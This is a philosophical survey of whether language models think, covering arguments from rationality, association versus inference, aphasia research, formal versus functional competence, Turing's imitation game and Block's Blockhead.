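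For language models, this raises the worry that predicting text selects for states that track words rather than the things they describe. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that later training can select for states that track the world, because human raters prefer factually accurate answers. Stoljar and Zhang's argument depends on the same contrast between words and the world.

### The argument from rationality

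Stoljar and Zhang argue from what it takes to be a thinker. Their argument has two premises:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.

It follows that language models do not think, since otherwise they would be both rational and not rational.

Being rational here means making correct inferences in most cases. An inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail or at least support the conclusion. Gottlieb and colleagues report that Stoljar and Zhang offer premise 1 as generally true, so it is compatible with the many errors psychologists have found in human reasoning. To support this premise, Stoljar and Zhang describe something that never responds correctly to its evidence. They think we should conclude that it is not a thinker at all, rather than that it is an extremely irrational one.

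Stoljar and Zhang base premise 2 on the claim that a model's evidence concerns only the statistics of words, such as how often "yellow" follows "bananas are". They argue that facts about the word "bananas" do not support conclusions about bananas. A model that drew conclusions about the world from such evidence would constantly commit the use-mention fallacy, which is confusing a word with what it stands for. They allow that a model might draw correct conclusions about words, but then it would at best be thinking about words.

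Millière and Buckner object that the argument is weaker if models can acquire states that represent the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that models plausibly do acquire such states, according to several theories of representation, though it is less clear that these states amount to beliefs.

Premise 2 also seems to confuse the process of learning with what is learned. A model receives only sequences of tokens, but it doesn't follow that its premises are about tokens. A person's brain receives only nerve impulses, but hardly anyone's beliefs are about them.

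Even if the evidence were all about words, it could support conclusions about the world. People are more likely to write "bananas are yellow" if bananas are yellow, so how often the sentence appears is some evidence of their colour. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that it is evidence only for someone who already knows that writers often describe the world truthfully. That is fair, but they would then need to show that a model could not learn that too.

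Premise 1 has a different problem. The example of a creature that never responds correctly to its evidence supports only the weaker principle that a thinker must sometimes infer correctly. A system that inferred correctly a third of the time would differ from that creature, though it would not be rational in Stoljar and Zhang's sense. They could use the weaker principle only if a model's inferences were always fallacious.

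### Bad inferences are still inferences

Gottlieb and colleagues reject premise 1 outright. They argue that anything irrational in the relevant sense makes incorrect inferences, and anything that makes incorrect inferences makes inferences. Making inferences is a way of thinking, so an irrational language model would be a thinker. Stoljar and Zhang accept that irrationality involves incorrect inference and that inference is thinking. The remaining question is whether an incorrect inference is an inference, and ordinary usage suggests that it is. A maths teacher who finds a faulty step in a student's work concludes that the student made a bad inference, not that the student made none.

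Gottlieb and colleagues argue that three rival theories of inference agree on this:

- People can take their premises to support their conclusion, as Boghossian requires, even when they are wrong about it, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick.
- The built-in rules that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require could be bad ones. One might lead from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet" to "it rained".
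- Buckner's lioness could misjudge the riverbed. If a storm has left the sand slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe's legs, she gets a kick in the head, but she has still made an inference.

This shows that any particular inference can be bad, but not obviously that all of a thinker's inferences could be. An illegal chess move made by mistake is still a move in the game, but someone whose every move was illegal would not be playing chess. Stoljar and Zhang could likewise say that a system whose every inference was bad would not be thinking.

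Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory offers the best answer to this objection, since it does not require any of the built-in rules to be good. Wet ground does give some support to the conclusion that it rained, so a clearer example than the rule about rain would be a mind whose only rule led from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "it rained" to "the ground is not wet". On their theory, this mind would make inferences, all of them incorrect. Anyone who thinks we can attribute beliefs to something only if those beliefs mostly make sense together will deny that such a mind is possible. The dispute over premise 1 therefore depends on a more general disagreement about what it takes to have beliefs.

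### If they think, do they only associate?

Gottlieb and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that language models have mental states that represent the world, and ask how a model gets from one such state to the next. They suspect that models are neither rational nor irrational, because if models think at all, they probably do so by association rather than inference.

They also warn that being able to write programs or play chess does not prove that a model makes inferences. On a common view in psychology, the visual system infers the layout of a scene from ambiguous patterns of light, but we would not say that a person makes inferences whenever she looks around, because only a part of her is making them. Similarly, something in a language model might make inferences without the model itself doing so.

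Their test relies on the idea that associations do not respond to reasons. If you eat lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and then vomit, its smell will probably make you feel sick from then on, even if you learn that someone had poisoned that plate. To weaken the association, you would need extinction (repeatedly smelling lutefisk without getting sick) or counterconditioning (pairing the smell with something pleasant). Gottlieb and colleagues propose that if only these two methods can directly change a transition between mental states, the transition is probably associative. The word "directly" excludes interventions such as brain damage, which could disrupt any kind of thinking.

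They apply the test to four ways of changing what a language model does.

A model trained only on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would continue "sleep" with "furiously". If engineers then trained it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" seldom follows "sleep", it would gradually switch to something like "peacefully". Gottlieb and colleagues classify this effect of further pretraining as extinction.

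A model that has read many internet forums might answer users with "that's a stupid question". Training on human feedback makes such replies less likely when raters score them badly. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as counterconditioning, with the low score as the penalty. They assume only that the score discourages the behaviour, not that the model feels anything.

**Temperature** controls how random the output is. The program divides every token's score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.35 at 2, but it remains the most likely word. A model asked where Paris is might vary between "In France" and "France, which is in Europe" at a higher temperature. Gottlieb and colleagues do not count changing the temperature as a direct change to any transition. They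 compare it to electrodes that make you think of food whenever you attempt an equation, which would not show how you did equations before.

When people chat with models, they appear to give them reasons, and the models appear to respond to those reasons. But Gottlieb and colleagues deny that chatting changes a model's transitions through reasons.

Gottlieb and colleagues' treatment of the two kinds of training is open to objection, because training can alter any transition in a network, whether associative or inferential. If a network had learned a general rule for long division, enough training on wrong answers would destroy its ability to divide, but this would not show that it had only been associating. They disregard the electrodes because electrodes too would affect both kinds of transition. They can reply that training, unlike the electrodes, responds to the particular output it changes,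 but that does not make training a better test of which kind a transition is.

The test therefore depends on whether reasons can change what a model does, which makes chatting the decisive case.

### Can a reason given in conversation be the model's own?

Gottlieb and colleagues discuss a prompt that pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7. They grant that a model that answers 9 for 4 does not look as if it is learning by association, especially if it applies a rule. The example is weaker than they allow, because 3, 5, 7, 9 is a familiar series that a model could continue by association. Asking about 40 would be a better test, because the rule y = 2x + 1 gives 81, which does not come next in the series.

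Their main argument about chatting concerns what it is to act for a reason. Being healthy is a reason to eat vegetables, but it is not your reason if you eat them only to please your parents. In the same way, "Baltimore is not in Texas" is a good reason to stop thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues ask whether it could be the model's reason, and argue that it could not:

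1. A consideration can be a thinker's own reason only if the thinker believes it.
2. A language model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights.
3. Chatting does not change the weights.
4. So nothing that a model is told in a chat can become its own reason.

The second step is the weakest. It may be true of standing beliefs, such as your belief that Paris is in France, which you keep while asleep. But Gottlieb and colleagues also count judgements made in the moment as thoughts. Such a judgement could exist in the network's activity, which changes with every token even though the weights stay the same. During a conversation, programs usually keep the intermediate results the network computed for earlier text and use them to produce each new word. So a model that has read "Baltimore is not in Texas" is in a different state from one that has not, and the difference can affect everything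 it writes afterwards.

A case of amnesia suggests that reasoning doesn't require lasting storage. This comparison is also not from the published debate. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could form very few lasting memories. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584. He remembered it for about 15 minutes by working on it continuously. He explained that the digits add up to 17, so if you remember the 8 and subtract it, you have 9, which splits into 5 and 4. Soon after his attention shifted, he had forgotten both the number and the method. Yet he had plainly been reasoning, and the sum of the digits was one of his reasons.

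Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that Molaison held short-lived beliefs in the activity of his brain. But then beliefs do not need lasting storage, and they would have to explain why a model's activity could not hold beliefs too. Molaison does differ from a language model in important ways, since we already know that he was a thinker, and he had decades of perception and action behind him. The comparison shows only that frozen weights do not prevent language models from reasoning, not that the models do reason.

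If inference follows built-in rules, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold in *Non-Inferential Transitions* (2019), it is not surprising that a model's weights stay frozen while it chats. In their examples, the same rule lets us conclude from bad weather that a game is cancelled and from an apple being wax that it is inedible. Only the premises change. If a model had such a rule in its weights, chatting would supply new premises without needing to change the rule.

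Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether a reason might work without creating new beliefs, by redirecting the model's attention, the mechanism by which the network gives some earlier tokens more influence than others. But attention does not always respond to reasons, as when a gunshot makes you turn your head. They cite Susanna Siegel's view that we can call attention rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, as when someone skims a job application because of a conclusion drawn from prejudice. To know whether an inference controls a model's attention, we would first have to know whether the model makes inferences.

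This is their better point about chatting, and the objection about frozen weights doesn't defeat it. But telling a model "Baltimore is not in Texas" might only weaken the link between "Baltimore" and "capital of Texas" for the rest of the conversation. A model may therefore change its answer when we give it a reason without having inferred anything. We would have better evidence of inference if its answers followed the form of an argument even when we replaced the familiar subject matter with something new, or if researchers found that the network applies a general rule.

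### Between association and inference

Gottlieb and colleagues count any transition that is not an inference as association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think some transitions are neither. People can rotate an image in their minds to see whether two shapes match, and they take longer the further they have to turn it. This rotation follows rules of some kind, so it is not association. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that it is inference, because a logical rule works on parts like the subject and predicate of a sentence, and an image has no such parts. A network that transforms long lists of numbers might do something that is also neither. So even if the test correctly showed that models do not make inferences, it would take another argument to show that they only associate.

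Buckner's theory challenges the contrast between association and inference, since he regards inference as a refined form of association. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that the line between the two need not be sharp, as long as the only ways to change a model's transitions directly are extinction and counterconditioning. But those methods would also work on the lioness. After enough kicks from giraffes that looked stuck, she would presumably stop attacking them. By that test her hunting would be association, but Buckner counts it as inference.

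On Buckner's account, a language model needs general procedures that it can apply to unfamiliar cases in order to make inferences in the least demanding sense. Recalling that "cat" follows "curiosity killed the" is not enough, but the model does not need sentence-like thoughts or built-in logical rules. It could meet this standard well in some subjects and badly in others. Boghossian's theory requires much more. Supporters of the two theories could therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it makes inferences.

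## Does fluent language require thought?

In the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes argued that no machine could answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. He granted that a machine might cry out when touched in one place and ask what you wanted when touched in another. But he thought it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each response, and that no machine could hold enough of them to cope with everything that happens in life. People can cope, he thought, because reason is a general instrument that they can apply to any situation. His test therefore requires sensible replies on any subject. Producing words is not enough, since magpies and parrots can do that.

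In "Thought and Talk" (1975), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature must be able to interpret speech to have thoughts. He held that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, because a believer must grasp that she could be mistaken. He also thought that we grasp the difference between what is true and what someone merely takes to be true only by interpreting what other people say.

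Descartes claimed that apt speech requires thought, which would let us infer thought from fluency. Davidson claimed the converse, that thought requires speech. If he is right, a creature without language does not think, but a machine with language may or may not. Davidson also believed that speakers must have beliefs and intentions, but to apply this to a machine we would first have to know whether its sentences count as speech.

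### Thought without language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with severe aphasia on language and arithmetic. In one language task, the men heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man. Order also matters in arithmetic problems such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59.

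| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (out of 100, guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtraction (out of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Subtraction with the order of the numbers varied (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

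The sums with brackets are the closest match to grammar, because the solver has to see which parts belong together. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. Only 7 of the men's 52 wrong answers came from this mistake.

The men still had some language. They could match most single words to pictures, and S.O., a former university professor, correctly judged whether written sentences were grammatical 35 times out of 40. They are also unusual. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that, in earlier studies, people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding, tended to have the most severe problems with numbers. But a few clear exceptions are enough to show that adults can calculate without being able to use grammar.

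*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews other cases, in which people with severe aphasia can still plan, solve logical problems, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes.

Davidson could reply that all these people learned to think before they lost their language. Varley and colleagues allow that number words may help children acquire the concept of number. Deaf children whose parents do not sign are a harder case for him, because some spend years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such people can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some of their reasoning develops late. Davidson would have to say that they had no beliefs until they acquired a language, which is hard to accept.

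Brain imaging lets researchers test the same separation in healthy people. They first locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity while she reads sentences with activity while she reads lists of made-up words. Then they measure activity in those areas during other tasks. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language areas are largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other people's minds, and other brain networks handle these tasks.

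The brain's language areas are sometimes active during tasks that don't involve words. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that they responded while healthy people judged whether drawings showed plausible events. But S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had damaged most of these areas, did nearly as well on the drawings as healthy people. The patients are better evidence than the scans of whether the task requires these areas, because a brain area can be active during a task without being needed for it.

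Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, reached a different conclusion by comparing large groups of stroke patients. One task was to sort cards by a rule that the examiner changed without warning. Patients with aphasia worked out an average of 2.6 of the six rules, compared with 4.4 for patients without it. In another task, patients arranged pictures to tell a story. Those with aphasia scored 35%, and those without it scored 61%.

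Baldo and colleagues take this as evidence that language supports reasoning. But the patients with aphasia in the picture study had brain injuries about four times as large on average, and a statistical correction may not fully remove the effect of such a big difference. By the test's published norms, 7 of these 37 patients were also severely impaired at spotting what was missing from a picture, which takes little reasoning, compared with 5 who were severely impaired at arranging the story.

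They also studied a deaf woman known as Chelsea, who had no brain injury and first encountered language at 32. On a test of completing visual patterns, she got every item right when she only had to continue the pattern, but only 20% when she had to work out relations between its parts. She had also never been to school, so we can't tell how much of her difficulty came from her lack of language. These results suggest that language helps with some reasoning, which is compatible with the individual cases, since those show only that people can reason without it.

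### Fluent speech with impaired thought

Whether speech can continue without thought is more relevant to machines, and the human evidence here is weaker.

People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, with normal pace and intonation, but wrong or invented words make much of what they say hard to follow. They also understand language poorly, so their language is itself damaged, even though they can sound as if they are talking without thinking. Those in Baldo and colleagues' study were among the worst at sorting cards. Someone with this condition may also know exactly what she wants to say but be unable to find the words.

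Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, is a better case. People who have it typically have IQs between 50 and 70, but Fedorenko and colleagues call their language close to typical. Ursula Bellugi and her colleagues described an 18-year-old with an IQ of 49 whose drawing of an elephant was barely recognisable, but who could describe an elephant's ears and trunk in fluent sentences.

That is probably too generous. Annette Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues reported in 1997 that English speakers with the syndrome had trouble understanding sentences with embedded clauses, and that French speakers often failed to apply grammatical gender to made-up words. Children with the syndrome also usually start talking late. And a person with an IQ of 49 can still think. She remembers, wants things and draws conclusions, although she finds many problems hard.

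The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli described a more extreme mismatch in *The Mind of a Savant* (1995). Christopher, a man with brain damage who could not look after himself, could read, write or converse in more than fifteen languages. His scores on non-verbal intelligence tests ranged from about 40 to the mid-70s, while his verbal scores were around 90. His talent was mainly for vocabulary and word forms, and his sentences in the languages he learned later often followed English structure. He tended to translate word by word and could write nonsense without correcting it. His knowledge of languages far exceeded his reasoning, but his poor reasoning showed in his writing when a task needed both.

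Semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys people's knowledge of the world, is perhaps the closest human parallel to fluent speech with little knowledge behind it. Patients continue to speak grammatically but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when tested with pictures. Their speech becomes vaguer as they lose the meanings of more and more words.

None of these people speaks without thinking. Their cases show that grammar can survive serious damage to reasoning or knowledge, but conversation often suffers. *Theory of mind in utterance interpretation* lists several conditions, including schizophrenia and damage to the right side of the brain, in which people have trouble inferring what a speaker means. Other people lose much of their grammar but can still reason about what others think. In *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease*, people with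 Broca's aphasia, which makes speech halting, looked at pictures and said what the characters might be thinking. They could not produce complex sentences, but their short answers fitted the scenes. By Descartes' standard, these patients do better than a fluent speaker who misunderstands what others mean.

### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) uses this evidence to divide the ability to use language into two parts. One part, formal competence, is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. These include verb agreement and unusual constructions such as "a beautiful five days in New York", which is acceptable although "a days" is not.

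Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Mahowald and colleagues discuss four parts of it: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and understanding other people. In the human brain, these depend largely on networks outside the language areas.

They use the distinction to criticise two common inferences: that anything good at language must be good at thinking, and that a model that reasons badly must be a bad model of language. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, shows what is wrong with both. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", it wrote that "everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". The sentence is grammatical, but its meaning is unclear.

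Mahowald and colleagues thought that learning to predict words was enough for formal competence but probably not for functional competence. They did not rule out the latter, since text contains much information about the world. But they expected successful models to need separate mechanisms for the two, as the brain has. These mechanisms might emerge during training, or engineers might build them in, for example by connecting a model to a calculator.

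The gap they described has narrowed greatly. In 2020, GPT-3 could not reliably add three-digit numbers. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, reports that in December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students. Tenenbaum, one of Mahowald's co-authors, emphasises how uneven such results are. The same model scored less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. That is a good reason not to assume that a model's abilities are correlated as a person's are, but single failures have been a poor guide to what later models can do.

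Companies achieved much of this progress by training models beyond word prediction, which fits what Mahowald and colleagues expected. It is less clear whether the models needed separate mechanisms. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for such mechanisms in five models, using five formal tasks and five functional ones. For each task they found a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform the task alone. To check a circuit for verb agreement, for example, they gave the model "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity recorded for "The key on the cabinet". If the model still predicted "are", the circuit was enough for the task.

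The circuits for formal tasks shared few connections with the circuits for functional tasks, which looks like the separation in the brain. But the formal circuits also shared few connections with one another, so they did not form a single language network like the one in humans. When Hanna and colleagues used the circuit for one task to perform another, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, which was closer to the prediction.

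This is weak support for the prediction. Even a clear separation would not show that the separation made a model good at functional tasks. Mahowald and colleagues also accept that a system organised differently from the brain could, in theory, behave the same way.

### How much can a machine learn from language?

In their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argue that language can express only part of what people know. A sentence can state that a painting is by either Picasso or Twombly, which no picture could show. But sentences are bad at conveying the brushwork, or the movements a surfer makes on a wave. People learn such things by looking, practising and copying others.

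Browning and LeCun also argue that words convey little to someone without background knowledge. "The box was in the pen" makes sense to people who know that a box could fit in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Models can pick up some of this background from the surrounding text, and Browning and LeCun credit them with some real understanding but call it shallow, like that of a student who repeats a lecturer's jargon. They conclude that a system trained only on language will never come close to human intelligence.

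Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote in 2022 that models could remember roughly a paragraph, but Llama 3.1, released two years later, could take in about 128,000 tokens at once. They also said that a model could explain long division without being able to do it. Many newer models train on images as well as text, so the conclusion doesn't apply to them directly. LeCun has not changed his mind about systems built around language. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him saying that they "fool us into thinking they are smart".

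The feel of surfing may be impossible to put into words, but a model might still learn how objects move from millions of descriptions of them. How much a model can learn from text is an empirical question. Even if Browning and LeCun are right, a machine that lacks most of what people know could still think about the rest. Someone who has never seen a painting can reason about the price of one. Their argument is strongest as a reason to doubt that a model trained only on text understands the world as people do.

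Tenenbaum agrees that intelligence involves much more than language. He thinks it begins with the ability to build a model of the world and use it to predict the effects of one's actions. Mice and infants do this without language.

He and his colleagues build systems in which a language model is only one component. In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged which colour was more likely to fall if someone bumped the table. A language model translated each description into a computer program, which simulated the bump. The simulations predicted people's judgements almost as well as simulations had in an earlier version that used pictures.

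This shows that a system can reason in a humanlike way when language and simulation are separate, but it doesn't rule out a language model doing both. In another of Tenenbaum's prototypes, which judges athletes' strength from their match results, the language model also has to decide what is relevant. When told that a player has a stomach virus, it has to suggest how this might affect her performance. On an undemanding account of inference, such as Buckner's, that could already count as thinking.

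### From human brains to fluent machines

Premise 3 of the argument about language models is that fluent language can exist without thought. If fluency means producing grammatical sentences, evidence from humans makes this very plausible, because the brain areas used to build sentences are largely separate from those used to reason.

If fluency means replying aptly on any subject, people need more than the brain's language areas for it. They also use other brain networks to explain a proof or notice that a friend is being sarcastic. A machine with only the equivalent of the language areas should write like GPT-2, with good grammar but little sense. Millière and Buckner report that leading models now match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, so these models must somehow do at least part of what the other networks do in people.

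Fluent language doesn't prove that a machine thinks. A child has to think to multiply 36 by 4, but a pocket calculator does not. An ability that requires thought in people may not require it in a machine.

Conversation is harder to explain in this way than arithmetic because it can cover any subject. Suppose that only ten sensible words could follow each word in a conversation. A conversation of 100 words could then go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No real machine could store a reply for every possibility, as the imaginary Blockhead does, so a model needs a more general way to produce replies. Descartes may have been right that replying aptly on any subject requires a general ability, but he was wrong to think that no machine could have one.

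The general ability might be an ability to reuse other people's thoughts. A model's training text contains the results of an enormous amount of human thinking, and a system good at adapting them could seem thoughtful on almost any familiar subject. *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, Vallor's essay about GPT-3, argues that the model reproduces the patterns in which people express thought without having "any thoughts to express". Part of her evidence is an essay on machine consciousness in which GPT-3 kept reversing its position. That was a fair point about GPT-3, but if incoherence is evidence that a model does not think, then defending a consistent position against new objections is at least some evidence that a model does.

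The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such replies would be without thought. We cannot estimate this from human cases, because everyone who has ever replied aptly on a wide range of subjects could think, and there are no unthinking people to compare them with. The evidence from the brain therefore does not justify concluding either that a fluent machine thinks or that its fluency is no evidence of thought.

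### Language as a medium of thought

Language and thought may also be less separate than the patients' cases suggest. Tenenbaum says language is "also a medium of thought", which people use to plan far ahead, solve problems and recall relevant facts. Baldo and colleagues cite experiments in which healthy people did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to repeat irrelevant syllables aloud. Tapping a rhythm disrupted them much less, so distraction was probably not the only cause. Baldo and colleagues also quote the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who lost her inner speech after a stroke. She recalled that she could still think in pictures, but not in the same way as before.

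Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words can help people think, for instance by reducing a picture of nine objects to "nine". But they point out that the numeral "9" does this too, and that mathematics does not engage the brain's language areas. Language might therefore be one of several useful sets of symbols, which would explain why losing it makes some problems harder without making thought impossible.

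In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull goes much further and argues that language creates thoughts rather than expressing them. This view suggests that a machine that had mastered language could create thoughts. But Watumull and Chomsky have also argued, in a jointly written piece, that ChatGPT learns impossible languages as easily as human ones. If they are right, ChatGPT does not have language in the relevant sense, and its fluent text does not show that it has any thoughts.

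The weaker claim, that people do some of their thinking in words, is more plausible and also matters for machines. When someone works through a multiplication on paper, the writing is part of how she reaches the answer. A model's text could likewise be part of how it reaches an answer. But a notebook full of correct sums does not think, because words are part of thinking only if something uses them to get from one thought to the next.

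## What did Turing's test claim to show, and what do machines that pass it show?

Anyone who talks to a machine sees its words but not what produced them. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed to judge machines by their words alone. He saw little point in starting with definitions of "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, an opinion poll would decide whether machines think, which he called absurd. So he replaced the question of whether machines think with a game.

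Turing starts with a game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, who puts typed questions to both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the judge will be wrong as often if a machine takes the man's place. Later in the paper, the machine's opponent is a man. Most people now understand the test as a contest between a machine and a person, each claiming to be the human.

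Typing keeps looks and voices out of the contest, and questions can cover almost any human activity. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, finds a checkmate in one move, and takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. It answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

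### What a pass was meant to show

Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once, because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing considered this a very strong objection, but thought it need not trouble us if a machine could play the game well. So the test could at most show that a machine thinks, since a machine that thinks might still fail it.

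Turing may have meant even less than that. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said that passing the test was not the same as thinking but "near enough for our present purposes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* interprets him as claiming only that a machine's ability to converse with us gives us good grounds to think it intelligent. On this reading, passing the test is evidence of intelligence that other evidence could outweigh.

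The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had set a different standard in 1949. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, only the machine could know whether it thinks. The same would be true of people, so each of us would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. He wrote that instead of arguing about this forever, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

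Turing suspected that Jefferson would accept the oral examination as a test. Teachers already use it to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines examining a machine on its own sonnet, which begins, like Shakespeare's, by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody would want to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

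Each question depends on the previous answer, so a student who had only memorised a commentary would soon be unable to reply. This exchange is no longer much use as a test, because it has been in print since 1950 and language models have very probably trained on it. An examiner today would need to ask about a poem that nobody had discussed.

The argument that we must either accept the test or doubt other minds is less convincing, because we have more evidence about other people than what they say. They have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, so it is reasonable to suppose that they produce words the way we do. Someone can therefore accept conversation as evidence that a person thinks without accepting it as evidence that a machine does.

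Ada Lovelace had raised another objection in the 1840s, in her account of a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because a person can know a machine's rules without knowing everything that follows from them. He also wondered whether human originality is so different, since a new idea may grow out of something a teacher taught. A critic could still say that a surprised engineer has merely failed to do the calculation, but Turing also had a fuller answer, which was that a machine might learn.

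### Teaching a child machine

Turing guessed that a program able to play the game well would take up about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need about fifty years to write it. He concluded that a faster method seemed desirable.

Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program could be short. The dispute about universal grammar is partly about how much mechanism a child is born with.

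Nobody would find a good child program at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and change it. Turing compared this to evolution, with the program's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a change that would fix it.

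Turing suggested that a machine's education could include rewards and punishments. He defined a punishment as something that makes the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward as something that makes it more likely to. He pointed out that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings. Reinforcement learning today uses rewards in the same sense.

Turing also saw why rewards and punishments could not be the only way to teach. A pupil with no other source of information would learn no more from each one than the answer to a yes-or-no question. He remarked that a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would "feel very sore indeed" by the end. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so identifying one of 26 letters takes nearly five answers. A text of 1,000 letters would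 take almost 5,000 if the child knew nothing about English.

Pretraining avoids this bottleneck. When a model predicts the next token, the text provides the right answer, not just whether the guess was right. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens to choose from, and identifying one could take 17 yes-or-no answers. Most tokens are partly predictable, so each one usually gives the model less information than that. But reinforcement learning often provides only a single score at the end of a long solution, which gives the model much less information per token.

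Turing also wanted to give the machine information through other channels. Once it had learned to obey through rewards and punishments, its teacher would give it orders in a symbolic language. In one version, the machine would also have a complete system of logic built in. It would derive the order to do its homework from "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", and then start on it. Such a machine would follow built-in rules of inference like those Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. Nobody built such rules into today's language models, so if the models make inferences, they must have learned to.

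A learning machine can seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules should describe everything it will ever do, yet learning seems to change them. Turing answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. When a language model is trained, its weights change while the procedure for adjusting them stays the same.

Turing expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the machine. This was his fuller reply to Lovelace, since engineers cannot have ordered a machine to follow a procedure they do not know about. This ignorance also makes a pass harder to interpret, because people who do not know how a machine arrives at its answers cannot rule out a shortcut that works only for the questions the judge happened to ask.

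Turing clearly did not rule out that thought could come from unthinking learning. But he did little to show that it could, and admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He thought that only building the machine and playing the game would give his view satisfactory support.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses Blockhead, an imaginary machine that only looks up its replies, to argue that even a perfect performance would not prove intelligence. He imagines programmers who list every hour-long conversation in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

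Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess.

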